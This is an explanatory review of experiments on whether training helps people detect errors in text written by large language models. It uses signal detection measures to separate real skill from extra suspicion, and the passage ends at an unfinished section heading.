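# Whether Training Improves Human Detection of Errors in Machine-Generated Text

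## What counts as catching an error, and how a training effect is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. A model may invent a reference, misstate a formula or draw a conclusion that does not follow, and the faulty passage usually reads as smoothly as the correct text around it. The common safeguard is a human reader, such as a student weighing a chatbot's explanation or an editor checking a machine-written draft, but these readers miss many errors. Researchers have tried to help people catch more of them with short instructions, worked examples, lists of error types, practice with feedback, general lessons about AI and tutorials on a single model. Whether any of these methods works depends on what counts as catching an error, which experimenters have defined in different ways.

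### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

Source detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text, while error detection means finding what is wrong in a text, whatever its source. Many of the best-known training experiments measured source detection. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues taught crowd workers to tell human writing from the output of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) used feedback to build the same skill.

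Source detection, the ability to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, is of little practical use to chatbot users, who already know that a machine wrote the reply and need to know whether it is correct. People also write false things and machines write true ones, so learning to recognise a machine's rhythm or vocabulary doesn't help a reader judge whether a stated drug dose is right. The two skills overlap somewhat, since an error that no human would make can reveal that a machine wrote the text. But where researchers have measured both skills in the same people, being better at one has mostly not meant being better at the other.

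The clearest case is an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, which *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises. The researchers showed 697 people in five countries true and false tweets, some written by GPT-3 and some by real Twitter users, and asked whether each tweet was true and whether a person had written it. Respondents could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, but they were good at recognising false tweets, scoring 0.92 on those written by people and 0.89 on those written by GPT-3.

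Later work with newer models points the same way. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who rated authorship and authenticity on separate sliding scales. Participants could not reliably tell machine-written from human-written text, even when the machine was a small model. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which used the same platform, reports that people got worse at spotting fake news during long sessions while their source detection stayed fairly stable, which would be odd if both relied on the same ability. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Its participants' guesses about who had written a health dialogue were unrelated to how credible they found it. But AI had produced every dialogue, and rating credibility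 is not the same as finding an error, so the result only suggests that people judge authorship and credibility separately.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and threshold

An experiment on error detection needs to measure both the catch rate, which is the share of faulty items that a checker flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the checker wrongly flags. The catch rate is nearly useless on its own, because a checker who flags everything catches every error. A checker who lets errors pass shows over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong, while one who raises many false alarms shows under-reliance, which means rejecting output that is right.

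Both rates depend partly on the checker's threshold, the amount of suspicion that he or she needs before flagging an item. A nervous checker with a low threshold flags a great deal, and both rates go up together. A relaxed checker flags little, and both go down. Skill is something else, namely the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones at whatever threshold. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for observers looking for faint signals, separates skill from threshold with a measure called sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formula, which in the vocabulary of checking becomes:

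d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve's area below it. The curve is centred on zero and has a standard deviation of one, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(10%) is about −1.28.

The subtraction works because it cancels out the checker's threshold for flagging answers. The model assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the checker. These amounts follow a bell curve centered on 0 for sound answers and an equally wide one centered on a higher value, d′, for faulty answers. The checker flags any answer whose suspicion exceeds a threshold t. The share of faulty answers flagged has a z-value of d′ − t, and the share of sound answers flagged has a z-value of −t. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d′, the distance between the centers of the two curves.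 A d′ of 0 means that the curves coincide and the checker is guessing.

In an invented example, a checker reads 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong. Before training, the checker flags 12 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones. After training, on a comparable set of 100, the checker flags 18 of the wrong answers and 21 of the right ones. The last column shows what would have happened if the checker had kept the same skill and only lowered the threshold for flagging answers until it caught 60% of the wrong ones.

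| | Before training | After training | Old skill, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 30) | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Right answers flagged (of 70) | 7 | 21 | about 15 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30% | about 22% |
| Accuracy over all 100 answers | 75% | 67% | about 73% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.78 | 1.03 |

Accuracy fell from 75% (12 errors caught plus 63 sound answers left alone) to 67% (18 plus 49), even though the catch rate rose by half. Reporting the catch rate alone would therefore make the training look successful. The value of d′ also fell, from −0.253 − (−1.282) = 1.03 before training to 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78 afterwards. With one checker and 100 answers each time, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so the drop of 0.25 could easily be chance. The checker flagged more answers as errors after training, but the results show no improvement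 in judgement.

Accuracy, the figure experimenters report most readily, can mislead as badly as the catch rate because it depends on how many errors the test contains. If the checker's rates stay as they are but 70 of the 100 answers are wrong, accuracy rises from 55% to 63% after training, and the same training looks like a success. d′ does not depend on the proportion of wrong answers.

Extra suspicion can still be useful. The trained checker misses six fewer errors but raises 14 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about two and a third times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in a hospital. But a supervisor could get most of that effect without a course by asking the checker to be stricter, and in the example this would produce about 15 false alarms instead of 21.

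Research on fake news has already had this argument at full length, though about news headlines and not about AI output. Bad News and Go Viral! are browser games meant to build resistance to misinformation; in Bad News, players learn the tricks of the trade by spreading falsehoods themselves. Early evaluations compared average reliability ratings before and after play, and fake headlines duly scored lower afterwards. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, went back to the data of five such studies and separated skill from threshold. Wherever the true and fake items were comparable, the games had not made players better at telling them apart. Players simply called more of everything false. (In that literature a "hit" is usually a true item that a reader accepts, so its "more conservative" responding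 is what a checker of AI output would call a lower threshold for flagging. d′ comes out the same either way.)

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a larger pool of 33 experiments and 37,025 participants. It covers videos as well as games and uses a different statistical model. Both kinds of training improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. Sander van der Linden, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News, while Higham's group has argued against the game in more than one paper. Both groups agree that training succeeds when it improves discrimination, and that a general increase in disbelief does not count.

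d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers who collect graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers can relax that assumption by plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that a shift in threshold can itself have different causes. People may flag more after training because they have deliberately tightened their standard, or because everything looks a little more dubious to them, and the two rates alone cannot be used to tell which.

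### What a sound training experiment needs

A study of training needs an untrained comparison group because people change between tests even without teaching. They get used to the task, or they tire. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 judgements in a row. They may also grow wary from being asked repeatedly whether things are true. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists the results of 14 experiments on that game. In one, by Maertens and colleagues, the control group also became significantly more suspicious at the second test, though less so than the players. Without that group, researchers would have attributed the players' whole shift to the game.

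**Items with known answers.** Computing a catch rate requires knowing which items are faulty, so researchers often plant errors on purpose. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had secretly replaced some scores with others at least two points away. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The researchers discarded eight of the 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus on the right score was unclear or because spotting the mistake required knowledge from outside the video. They compared the remaining 26 with 80 AI scores close to the reference judgement. The experts' agreement ratings separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.77, equivalent to a d′ of roughly 1.04 if the curves are equally wide, which is almost the same as for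 the untrained checker in the invented case. Screening out such errors makes the answer key trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier than real work, which includes errors that need outside knowledge to spot.

Test items without errors need to be chosen as carefully as those with errors. In the first evaluation of Bad News, the researchers made up the false headlines, while the true ones had received wide press coverage. Many participants already knew that the true headlines were true and rated them near the top of the scale before playing, so the apparent gain in discrimination is weak evidence of a real improvement.

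Training can change the catch rate and the false-alarm rate in different ways. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which lessons on computer-generated faces raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real ones by 5. They gave their own trainees, 32 analysts working for the US government, a 30-minute lesson on the flaws of AI-generated images. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because the analysts raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points, with a wide margin from 0.7 to 27.7. The study tested whether people could tell AI-generated images from real ones, so it doesn't show whether training helps them find errors in text. It does show that training need not make people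 more suspicious of everything, and reporting only the catch rate would have hidden most of the benefit.

The test after training should use new items, because trainees may remember those they have already seen. But the new set may happen to be easier. Counterbalancing addresses this by having half the participants see set A before training and set B afterwards, while the other half see the sets in the reverse order. Kamali and colleagues did this with their images.

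Experiments on the game Bad News illustrate how the choice of test items can affect a measured training effect. In a study by Iyengar and colleagues, 1,002 Indian participants told true from fake headlines noticeably better after the game than before, but everyone saw the same headlines in the first test and the same headlines in the second. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the design with 150 participants, counterbalanced the headline sets, and found no significant gain in discrimination. The probable explanation is that the second set of headlines was easier, but this is uncertain because the gain was also absent among participants who saw the headlines in the original order. Differences between the two samples, or chance, may have played a part. Testing people on new items of the same kind cannot show whether a skill carries over to new subjects, new models or new kinds of error, which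 is called transfer.

Training effects need a delayed test because most people who learn to check AI output will be using the skill weeks later. An effect measured ten minutes after the lesson may be largely fresh memory and temporary alertness. Kamali and colleagues cite the evaluation of Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", where a 26.5% improvement among American readers did not persist. Their own experiment took 90 minutes, including the lesson, so it does not show how long the analysts kept their gain. All the analysts received the training, so the experiment also cannot separate the benefit of the lesson from the benefit of having already practised on 40 images.

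Studies seldom meet all of these requirements, though each is modest. Of the 14 experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, 13 tested people before and after play. Three of those 13 used different headlines in the second test, and none of the three had a control group.

### How many errors untrained people report

Measuring improvement requires a baseline, and *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a discouraging one for everyday users. The researchers built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics, placed it in an environment like that of an online course, and programmed it to make specific factual errors on the topics being taught. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and the web. Each chatbot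 reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for reports.

On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the university where Li teaches. Some learners may have noticed something odd and not bothered to press the button, so the share of errors noticed could be somewhat higher, but judging by the practice problems, it cannot have been very high. Learners who met errors answered 25% to 30% of these problems correctly, against 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none, so they had evidently believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers could not fully randomize who was in which group, but a gap that large is hard to explain by differences between the groups.

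The interviews suggest why the textbook and the search engine helped so little. Many learners checked a reply only when it clashed with something they already knew. That is a reasonable habit for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice many clashes. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did because it was articulate and confident.

Learners were less likely to report errors if they had less experience with chatbots or if their first language was not English. When the chatbot was wrong, performance on the practice problems dropped more among women and among learners who knew less statistics to begin with. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

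That last finding is not necessarily a reason to teach distrust, because low trust may only mean a low threshold for flagging errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people who searched for information with a chatbot, higher trust went with lower accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was wrong but with higher accuracy when it was right. Knowledge of how chatbots work also went with higher accuracy when the first answer was wrong, and the paper does not list it among the factors whose effect changed sign, so it is a more promising candidate for training.

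Li's group has since tried changing the chatbot instead of training the learners. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led them to adopt fewer wrong answers, with mixed effects on what they learned. A hedge on every reply, right or wrong, doesn't show which replies to doubt, so unless it prompts people to check, it can only lower their threshold for calling a reply wrong. The researchers found that learners needed a more credible signal.

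## Short instructions, annotated examples and paired texts

The quickest way to train checkers is to teach them for a few minutes before the task. Clark and colleagues tested three versions of this training in 2021, and people still cite their experiment to argue that training does not work. The experiment measured source detection and used text from GPT-2 and GPT-3, both long out of date. But the researchers used the same passages for every version and published detailed results, so readers can estimate how much of the gain came from skill and how much from extra suspicion.

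### What untrained readers looked at

The researchers recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words, rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and commented on the rating. A person's five passages were all stories, all local news or all recipes. To get machine texts that matched the human ones, the researchers gave the model three human samples and an opening, such as a headline and first sentence, and had it continue.

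Readers who had to tell human text from GPT-2's were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3 they were right 49.9% of the time, which is what guessing would give. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. In the GPT-3 groups, readers judged about two thirds of the passages to be human-written, although only half were. About half of their ratings were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, much the same share as in the GPT-2 groups.

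The researchers then sorted a random sample of 150 comments from the GPT-3 groups. Of the reasons they found, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, style or level of detail. Another 25% concerned content, meaning what the text said and whether it made sense, and the remaining 28% rested on beliefs about what machines can do. Spelling, grammar and punctuation alone came up in 45 of the 150 comments, but they were poor clues because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. One took a grammatical slip as a sign of a careless person, while another took it as a sign of a clumsy machine. One reader took a missing Oxford comma as proof of a human author, reasoning that a computer would have included it. Another reasoned that a piece with a quotation in it had to be human, because AI cannot interview people. A language model can make up quotations,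 so this reader would have accepted a fabricated one as evidence of a human author.

Looking at form first does even more harm in error detection, because a false claim can be perfectly written. *Style Over Substance* (2023) planted factual and grammatical errors in machine-written answers and found that crowd workers favoured long answers and had little ability to check facts. A plausible reason, given in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), is that paid annotators look for shortcuts, and fluency takes less effort to judge than factual accuracy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that the problem persists with newer models. Evaluators were more satisfied with answers that went into depth and gave many references, even when their credibility was questionable, and the density of information hid contradictions and factual errors.

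### Three lessons of a few minutes

For the training experiment, Clark and colleagues recruited 1,170 new people, 130 for each combination of domain and training format. Each person received one of three lessons, then judged five passages from the same human and GPT-3 texts as before.

The Instructions format was a longer version of the task description. It listed repetition and factual accuracy as features that could help readers identify machine text, and grammar, spelling and style as features that could mislead them. The researchers chose these features partly from a pilot study, in which the most accurate readers looked at things like repetition and were less likely to mention style. Trainees only had to read the advice, so it was the easiest training to ignore, and the pay stayed at $1.25, the same as without training.

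In the Examples format, trainees did three practice rounds of the real task. In each round, they read a passage, guessed its source, and then saw the right answer with a short explanation of the clues in the text. Each domain had its own passages and explanations. The pay was $1.75.

The Comparison format used the same three practice passages but paired each with a passage from the opposite source that began from the same prompt. Trainees picked the one they thought a machine had written, then saw the answer and the same explanation. They read three more passages, and their pay rose to $2.25.

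The researchers based their pay on an estimated $10 an hour, so the extra money implies about three minutes of training for Examples and six for Comparison. They had also tried a fourth format, in which people rewrote machine text to sound more human, but dropped it after fewer than 30% of recruits stayed with the task and more than half of the submissions were unusable.

Accuracy was 52% after Instructions, 55% after Examples and 53% after Comparison, against 50% without training. Only the Examples gain was statistically significant (p < 0.003). Its effect size was 0.25 on Cohen's d, which means that the average trainee scored a quarter of a standard deviation above the average untrained reader. (Cohen's d compares two groups of people and is a different quantity from d′.)

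The Examples gain was 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, and none of the three was significant on its own. This is weaker evidence against the training than it seems, because each group had only 130 people and the researchers, correcting for many comparisons, required p below 0.0033 instead of the usual 0.05. Judging by the spread of scores in the untrained groups, the story gain was probably a little under three standard errors, which would easily pass the usual threshold.

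Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The researchers reused the readers from the first experiment as the untrained group instead of recruiting a new one alongside the trained groups, so any difference between the two rounds of recruitment would look like an effect of training. They also excluded 445 people across the two experiments, nearly a fifth of the total, because their explanations were copied, vague or inconsistent with their ratings. If one format caused more careless workers to quit or be excluded than another, the remaining groups would differ for reasons unrelated to teaching.

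### Skill or suspicion

Clark and colleagues did not report false alarm rates or d′, so the figures in this part are rough estimates calculated from their results.

Here a catch is a machine-written passage that a reader calls machine-written, and a false alarm is a human-written one that gets the same label. The paper lists the catch rate as "recall". It also gives the percentage of all passages that readers judged to be human, and subtracting this from 100% gives the share judged machine-written, M. About half the passages were machine-written, so M is roughly the average of the two rates, and therefore:

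false alarm rate ≈ 2M − catch rate

Untrained story readers, for example, judged 62.15% of passages to be human, so M was 37.85%. Their catch rate was 36%, so their false alarm rate was about 40% (2 × 37.85 − 36).

The table below gives the catch rate and then the false alarm rate for each domain. The last two columns use rates averaged over the three domains. The threshold measure is c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is 0 for a reader who leans neither way and positive for one who leans towards "human", so it falls as readers grow more suspicious.

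| Training | Stories | News | Recipes | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% / 40% | 37% / 32% | 34% / 34% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Instructions | 42% / 43% | 43% / 31% | 33% / 32% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Examples | 53% / 40% | 45% / 39% | 51% / 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Comparison | 57% / 46% | 48% / 44% | 46% / 45% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The Examples format seems to have taught some skill in stories, where the catch rate rose by 17 points while false alarms stayed near 40%. Results were similar for recipes, where the catch rate also rose by 17 points and false alarms rose by about 5. In news, both rates rose by 7 or 8 points, which is what extra suspicion alone would produce. Across the three domains, trainees caught half of the machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 39% of the human ones. Untrained readers who became suspicious enough to catch half would have flagged about half of the human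 passages too.

After Comparison training, readers caught as many machine-written passages as after Examples, but their false alarm rate was 45%, up from 35% without training. Most of that change came from a lower threshold for calling a passage machine-written. Every practice pair contained exactly one machine text, so trainees may have learned to expect that half of all passages are machine-written and rated accordingly. They later called 48% of passages machine-written, compared with 35% for untrained readers. Instructions barely changed readers' judgments, except perhaps in news.

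These estimates are rough. The two rates in the untrained news row imply an accuracy of about 52.5%, but the paper gives 51%. Working back from 51% would make the news gain from Examples about 10 points in catches and 6 in false alarms, which is slightly more favourable to the training. Rounding, or a mix of passages that was not exactly half and half, could move the other false alarm rates by a couple of points. Sampling error is larger than either. If all the judgements were independent, the gain of 0.25 in d′ from Examples would have a standard error of about 0.08, so it is probably real. The gap between Examples and Comparison could be chance.

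Even a real gain left the trainees with very little skill. Their d′ of 0.27 is about a quarter of what the invented checker in the worked example had before any training. Their confidence also grew more than their accuracy. After Examples training, 65% of ratings were "definitely", up from 50%, while accuracy rose by less than 6 points. For news, confidence rose 13 points and accuracy rose 2. A professional checker of AI output would be worse off after such a change, because a checker who feels sure is less likely to look anything up.

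### What trainees said, and how little they agreed

The researchers sorted another 150 comments, this time from people who had done the Examples training. Remarks about content rose from 25% to 50% of the reasons given, while remarks about form fell from 47% to 33% and those about what machines can do from 28% to 18%.

This is the most encouraging result for error detection, because most mistakes that matter are in the content. One comment in the sample objected to a recipe that told the cook to bake something in a preheated oven on top of the stove. That reader found an error even though the task was only to judge who wrote the recipe. Still, the trainees had just read three explanations by researchers that pointed to features of the text. Some trainees may have learned only what a good explanation sounds like, and nobody measured whether they noticed more errors.

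Agreement between readers stayed very low. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Untrained readers of GPT-3 passages scored between 0 and 0.05, and no trained group scored above 0.11. The group that scored 0.11 had read the Instructions for stories, but its accuracy was 50%, so whatever led its members to agree did not help them judge the passages.

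People who are nearly guessing can be expected to agree little. If two readers trained with Examples had only their small skill in common, and every machine passage had been equally easy to spot, alpha would have been about 0.01. The observed 0.06 probably reflects shared habits more than shared insight. The formats also gave trainees no common standard. Content reasons range from a repeated phrase to an impossible cooking step, and three explained passages do not establish how much weight each deserves.

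People can reach much better agreement when the teaching is long and the categories are defined. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained three contributors to code research papers with a fixed list of questions. Over three weeks the contributors coded two practice batches, compared their answers with the lead researchers' and discussed disagreements one to one. On yes-or-no questions they then matched the leads' consensus 81% of the time, which scored 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Judging whether a paper reports its number of annotators is much easier than judging whether a machine wrote a story, so the two results show only that low agreement is not inevitable.

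### Why the gains were small

The obvious explanation is that three examples are too few. The main support comes from an earlier study of GPT-2, which Clark and colleagues cite as evidence that trained readers can do better. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) showed people the opening of a passage and doubled its length after each guess, up to 192 tokens (well over 100 words). Mechanical Turk workers were right about 50% of the time even at full length. The researchers then walked 22 university students through ten hand-picked examples as a group before giving them the task, and the students were right 71.4% of the time on the full passages.

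Nobody can tell how much of that gap of about 20 points is due to training, because the students differed from the crowd workers in much more than the ten examples. On hidden test questions that told raters which answer to pick, the students were right 92% of the time and the crowd workers 83%, so the students were also reading more carefully. Both groups learned after each passage whether they had been right, which gave them some practice with feedback. The students' accuracy also varied widely after the same walk-through, from 58% to 85% among the ten who judged at least 26 full passages. Two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of passages.

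Detection also depended on the errors in the text. When Ippolito and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to its 40 likeliest next words at each step, students identified 64% of passages correctly. With looser settings, which allowed more odd word choices, they identified 71% to 77%. People noticed nonsense, such as a claim that Atlanta was the information hub of the nation's capital. Such readers can use errors to recognize machine-generated text, but only while the model makes errors that someone unfamiliar with the subject can see. GPT-3 made fewer of them, and the untrained readers tested by Loth and colleagues could not reliably pick out news texts by newer models either.

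Familiarity with the kind of text may help more than a handful of examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ArguGPT*, asked 43 English instructors in China to tell essays by language learners from essays by GPT models. The instructors scored 61.6% at first and 67.7% after one short round of self-training, in which they saw the right answers and reflected on them. The researchers attributed the high initial score to the instructors' experience of student writing. The 6-point gain is close to what Examples training produced in crowd workers, and some of it may come from having done the task once.

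Using many more examples does not guarantee a much larger gain either. In the image experiment by Kamali and colleagues, trainees saw 57 labelled images, and d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in threshold. The three short texts in the Examples format raised d′ by an estimated 0.25. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used images rather than texts and the trainees already did much better than chance before the lesson. But if the number of examples were the main limit, one would expect a bigger difference between the two gains.

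A second explanation is that none of the formats gave practice in finding errors. The explanations shown to trainees pointed out features that hinted at a text's source. The Instructions did list factual accuracy as something to watch, but someone reading a local news story about an unfamiliar town cannot tell from the page whether the details are true. If this explanation is right, the experiment provides little evidence either way about error detection. Unlike studies with longer training in error types, it neither planted mistakes nor asked anyone to mark them.

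Clark and colleagues put most weight on a third explanation, which is that readers came with wrong beliefs about machines and the training only partly corrected them.<br>

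## Error categories and marking the faulty passage

Readers who learn from three or four examples don't come away with a shared idea of what counts as an error. An error taxonomy, which is a fixed list of error types with definitions and examples, gives them one. In the usual training, people study the types and take a test. Those who pass then read texts, mark each span that looks wrong, name its type, rate its severity and explain the problem in a sentence. Because they have to mark particular words, they can't report only a vague sense that something is wrong.

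### Scarecrow's ten types

The best-known taxonomy for machine text is Scarecrow, which Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) presented in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* They wanted ordinary people to be able to criticise fluent machine text after one to two hours of training. They started from linguistics and from faults in real model output, then revised the list over several pilot rounds in which 30 crowd workers annotated 60 paragraphs. It ended up with ten types in three groups:

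- Language errors are faults in grammar and usage, redundancy, self-contradiction, "off-prompt" text (which ignores or contradicts the opening sentence) and incoherence, which covers anything else that makes no sense.
- Factual errors are bad math, commonsense errors, such as a dress made at a spa, and encyclopedic errors, which are statements the reader knows to be false, such as one that makes Justin Trudeau prime minister of Japan.
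- Reader issues are technical jargon and "Needs Google", meaning claims that a reader would have to look up. They are not necessarily errors.

The paper opens with a worked example in which GPT-3 had to continue the sentence "The long-rumored Apple car might finally become a reality." GPT-3 quoted the Financial Times on talks with contract manufacturers, then listed things Apple had supposedly done for its CarPlay software, and ended with an unrelated line about another Monday. The researchers marked seven spans. One was a usage error, because the phrase "loose ends" did not fit its context. Two were off-prompt, the turn to CarPlay and the closing line. The other four were commonsense errors. A company would be unlikely to hire 1,200 engineers during a product launch, and in-car software doesn't need a testing track. Apple would build its own car, not a Lincoln Navigator, which already exists.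 A fashion house's head of product design would not have the technical expertise to lead the integration of software and hardware.

A patient reader can find all seven marked errors without looking anything up, but the sentences are smooth enough that a hurried reader would probably miss some. None of the marks concerns the Financial Times quotation, which an editor would probably check first. If GPT-3 invented that quotation, a reader could not tell from the text alone.

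### What the trained workers did

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $40 for a combined course and test. After the lesson on each error type, they marked an error of that type in a short text for 5 points. Ten multiple-choice questions, in which they named the error type of a marked span, were worth 30 points in total. The last 20 points came from a full paragraph in which the researchers had identified seven errors. The pass mark was 90 out of 100.

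Workers who found at least five of the seven errors in that last exercise received full marks for it. Those who found fewer lost 4 points for every error they missed, so a worker who found only four lost 12 points and failed with 88, even with a perfect score elsewhere. The published rule for the exercise has no deduction for marking correct text, so it would not have screened out people who marked too much.

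Ten workers then read each of 1,308 paragraphs of news text without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They produced about 13,000 annotations containing more than 41,000 spans. The published totals give an average of 4.6 spans per worker for a paragraph by GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, 3.0 for one by GPT-3 and 2.9 for one by a human journalist, so the number of spans barely distinguishes GPT-3's text from human writing.

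Human and machine text differ more clearly in the types of error marked in them. Workers marked fewer encyclopedic, commonsense and coherence errors in human text, but more jargon and more claims to look up, probably because real news is full of names and figures. The errors marked in machine text also depended on how the researchers ran the model. When GPT-3 always produced the most likely next word, with a penalty for repetition, workers marked as few errors in its text as in human text. Without the penalty, it did worse than the older GPT-2 XL.

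This is consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's passages from human ones. Pooling hundreds of readings can reveal an average difference too small to help one reader judge one paragraph. The profiles cannot show that training helped, because Dou and colleagues had no untrained comparison group and their test selected workers as well as teaching them. They also planted no errors, so the share of real errors the workers caught is unknown.

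The three severity levels run from almost no effect on quality to text that is very hard to understand, so they measure how much an error disrupts reading. Calling a man named Paul "she" rates a 1. A worker who followed the definitions could also give a 1 to a wrong drug dose in a well-formed sentence, because the error doesn't make the sentence harder to read.

### Where trained workers agree

Dou and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.71 and 0.99, depending on the type of error. These figures are not comparable with the far lower ones for every group in Clark and colleagues' experiment, because Scarecrow's alpha counts every word in the paragraph, including those nobody marked. For bad math, nobody marked 99% of the words, so workers agreed almost perfectly by leaving the same words alone.

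The researchers therefore also took only the words that at least one worker had marked as a given error type and calculated what share a second worker had marked the same way. That share ranged from 12% for encyclopedic errors to 61% for off-prompt text, even though ten people read each paragraph.

They also compared each worker with the other nine. In the table below, "confirmed" is the share of words marked by one worker that at least one of the others marked as the same type. "Found" is the share of words marked by any of the other nine that the one worker also marked.

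| Type | Confirmed | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 88% | 35% |
| Off-prompt | 88% | 31% |
| Needs Google | 78% | 20% |
| Bad math | 72% | 14% |
| Incoherent | 69% | 15% |
| Technical jargon | 61% | 12% |
| Self-contradiction | 51% | 9% |
| Grammar and usage | 30% | 4% |
| Encyclopedic | 22% | 3% |
| Commonsense | 17% | 2% |

Dou and colleagues describe a single worker as having high precision and low recall, meaning that the worker's marks are mostly right but miss many errors. That description fits repetition and off-prompt text but not encyclopedic and commonsense errors, where about four in five of the words one worker marked had no matching mark from any of the other nine. The lone worker may have known something the others didn't, may have been wrong, or may have seen the same problem and given it a different name. Trained workers agreed least on false statements about the world,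 which matter most to someone relying on a chatbot's answer.

The training did teach people to notice claims that they could not confirm themselves. Ten workers read each paragraph, and in an average batch of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs they made about 483 "Needs Google" marks and only 14 encyclopedic ones. The instructions told workers not to look these claims up, so the "Needs Google" marks identify claims that somebody else would have to check.

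### Two weeks of training for ReaLMistake

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) trained people much more heavily for *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. Their dataset, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 70B to three kinds of task. The models had to write a maths problem to a specification, check a claim against evidence, or decide whether a factual question could be answered. Many of the factual questions contained a small falsehood.

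The 14 annotators, all faculty members or graduate students, received nine pages of instructions with many examples, then practised on five difficult cases for each task. The researchers checked this work by hand and gave detailed individual feedback. Anyone who made major mistakes got five more cases, and this continued until everyone understood the instructions, which took about two weeks. Annotators then spent about six minutes on each real case, and a second annotator verified each judgement. For the factual questions, they had to check every detail against Wikipedia or another reliable source.

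Three annotators later judged a sample of about 200 responses and scored an average F1 of 95.7 out of 100 against the dataset's labels. F1 is high only when both the share of flagged items that were faulty and the share of faulty items that were flagged are high. But about 62% of the GPT-4 responses and 80% of the Llama responses contained errors, so someone who flagged everything would have averaged an F1 of about 83.

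The catch and false alarm rates are better evidence. The published scores for GPT-4's responses imply that 58 of the 66 faulty ones were caught, with two false alarms among the 37 sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.8, compared with an estimated 0.27 for the crowd workers who learned source detection from three examples.

Several things besides the training probably contributed. The annotators were academics who had time and could look things up, and the researchers had chosen tasks with clear-cut answers and no maths beyond high school level. Some of the training also settled conventions. For instance, double-checking the answer in a maths solution counted as an error because the task had forbidden it. Annotators who learned that rule would agree with each other and with the labels, which came from the same trained team. Without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can say how much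 of the 2.8 came from the two weeks of training.

### How many marks hold up

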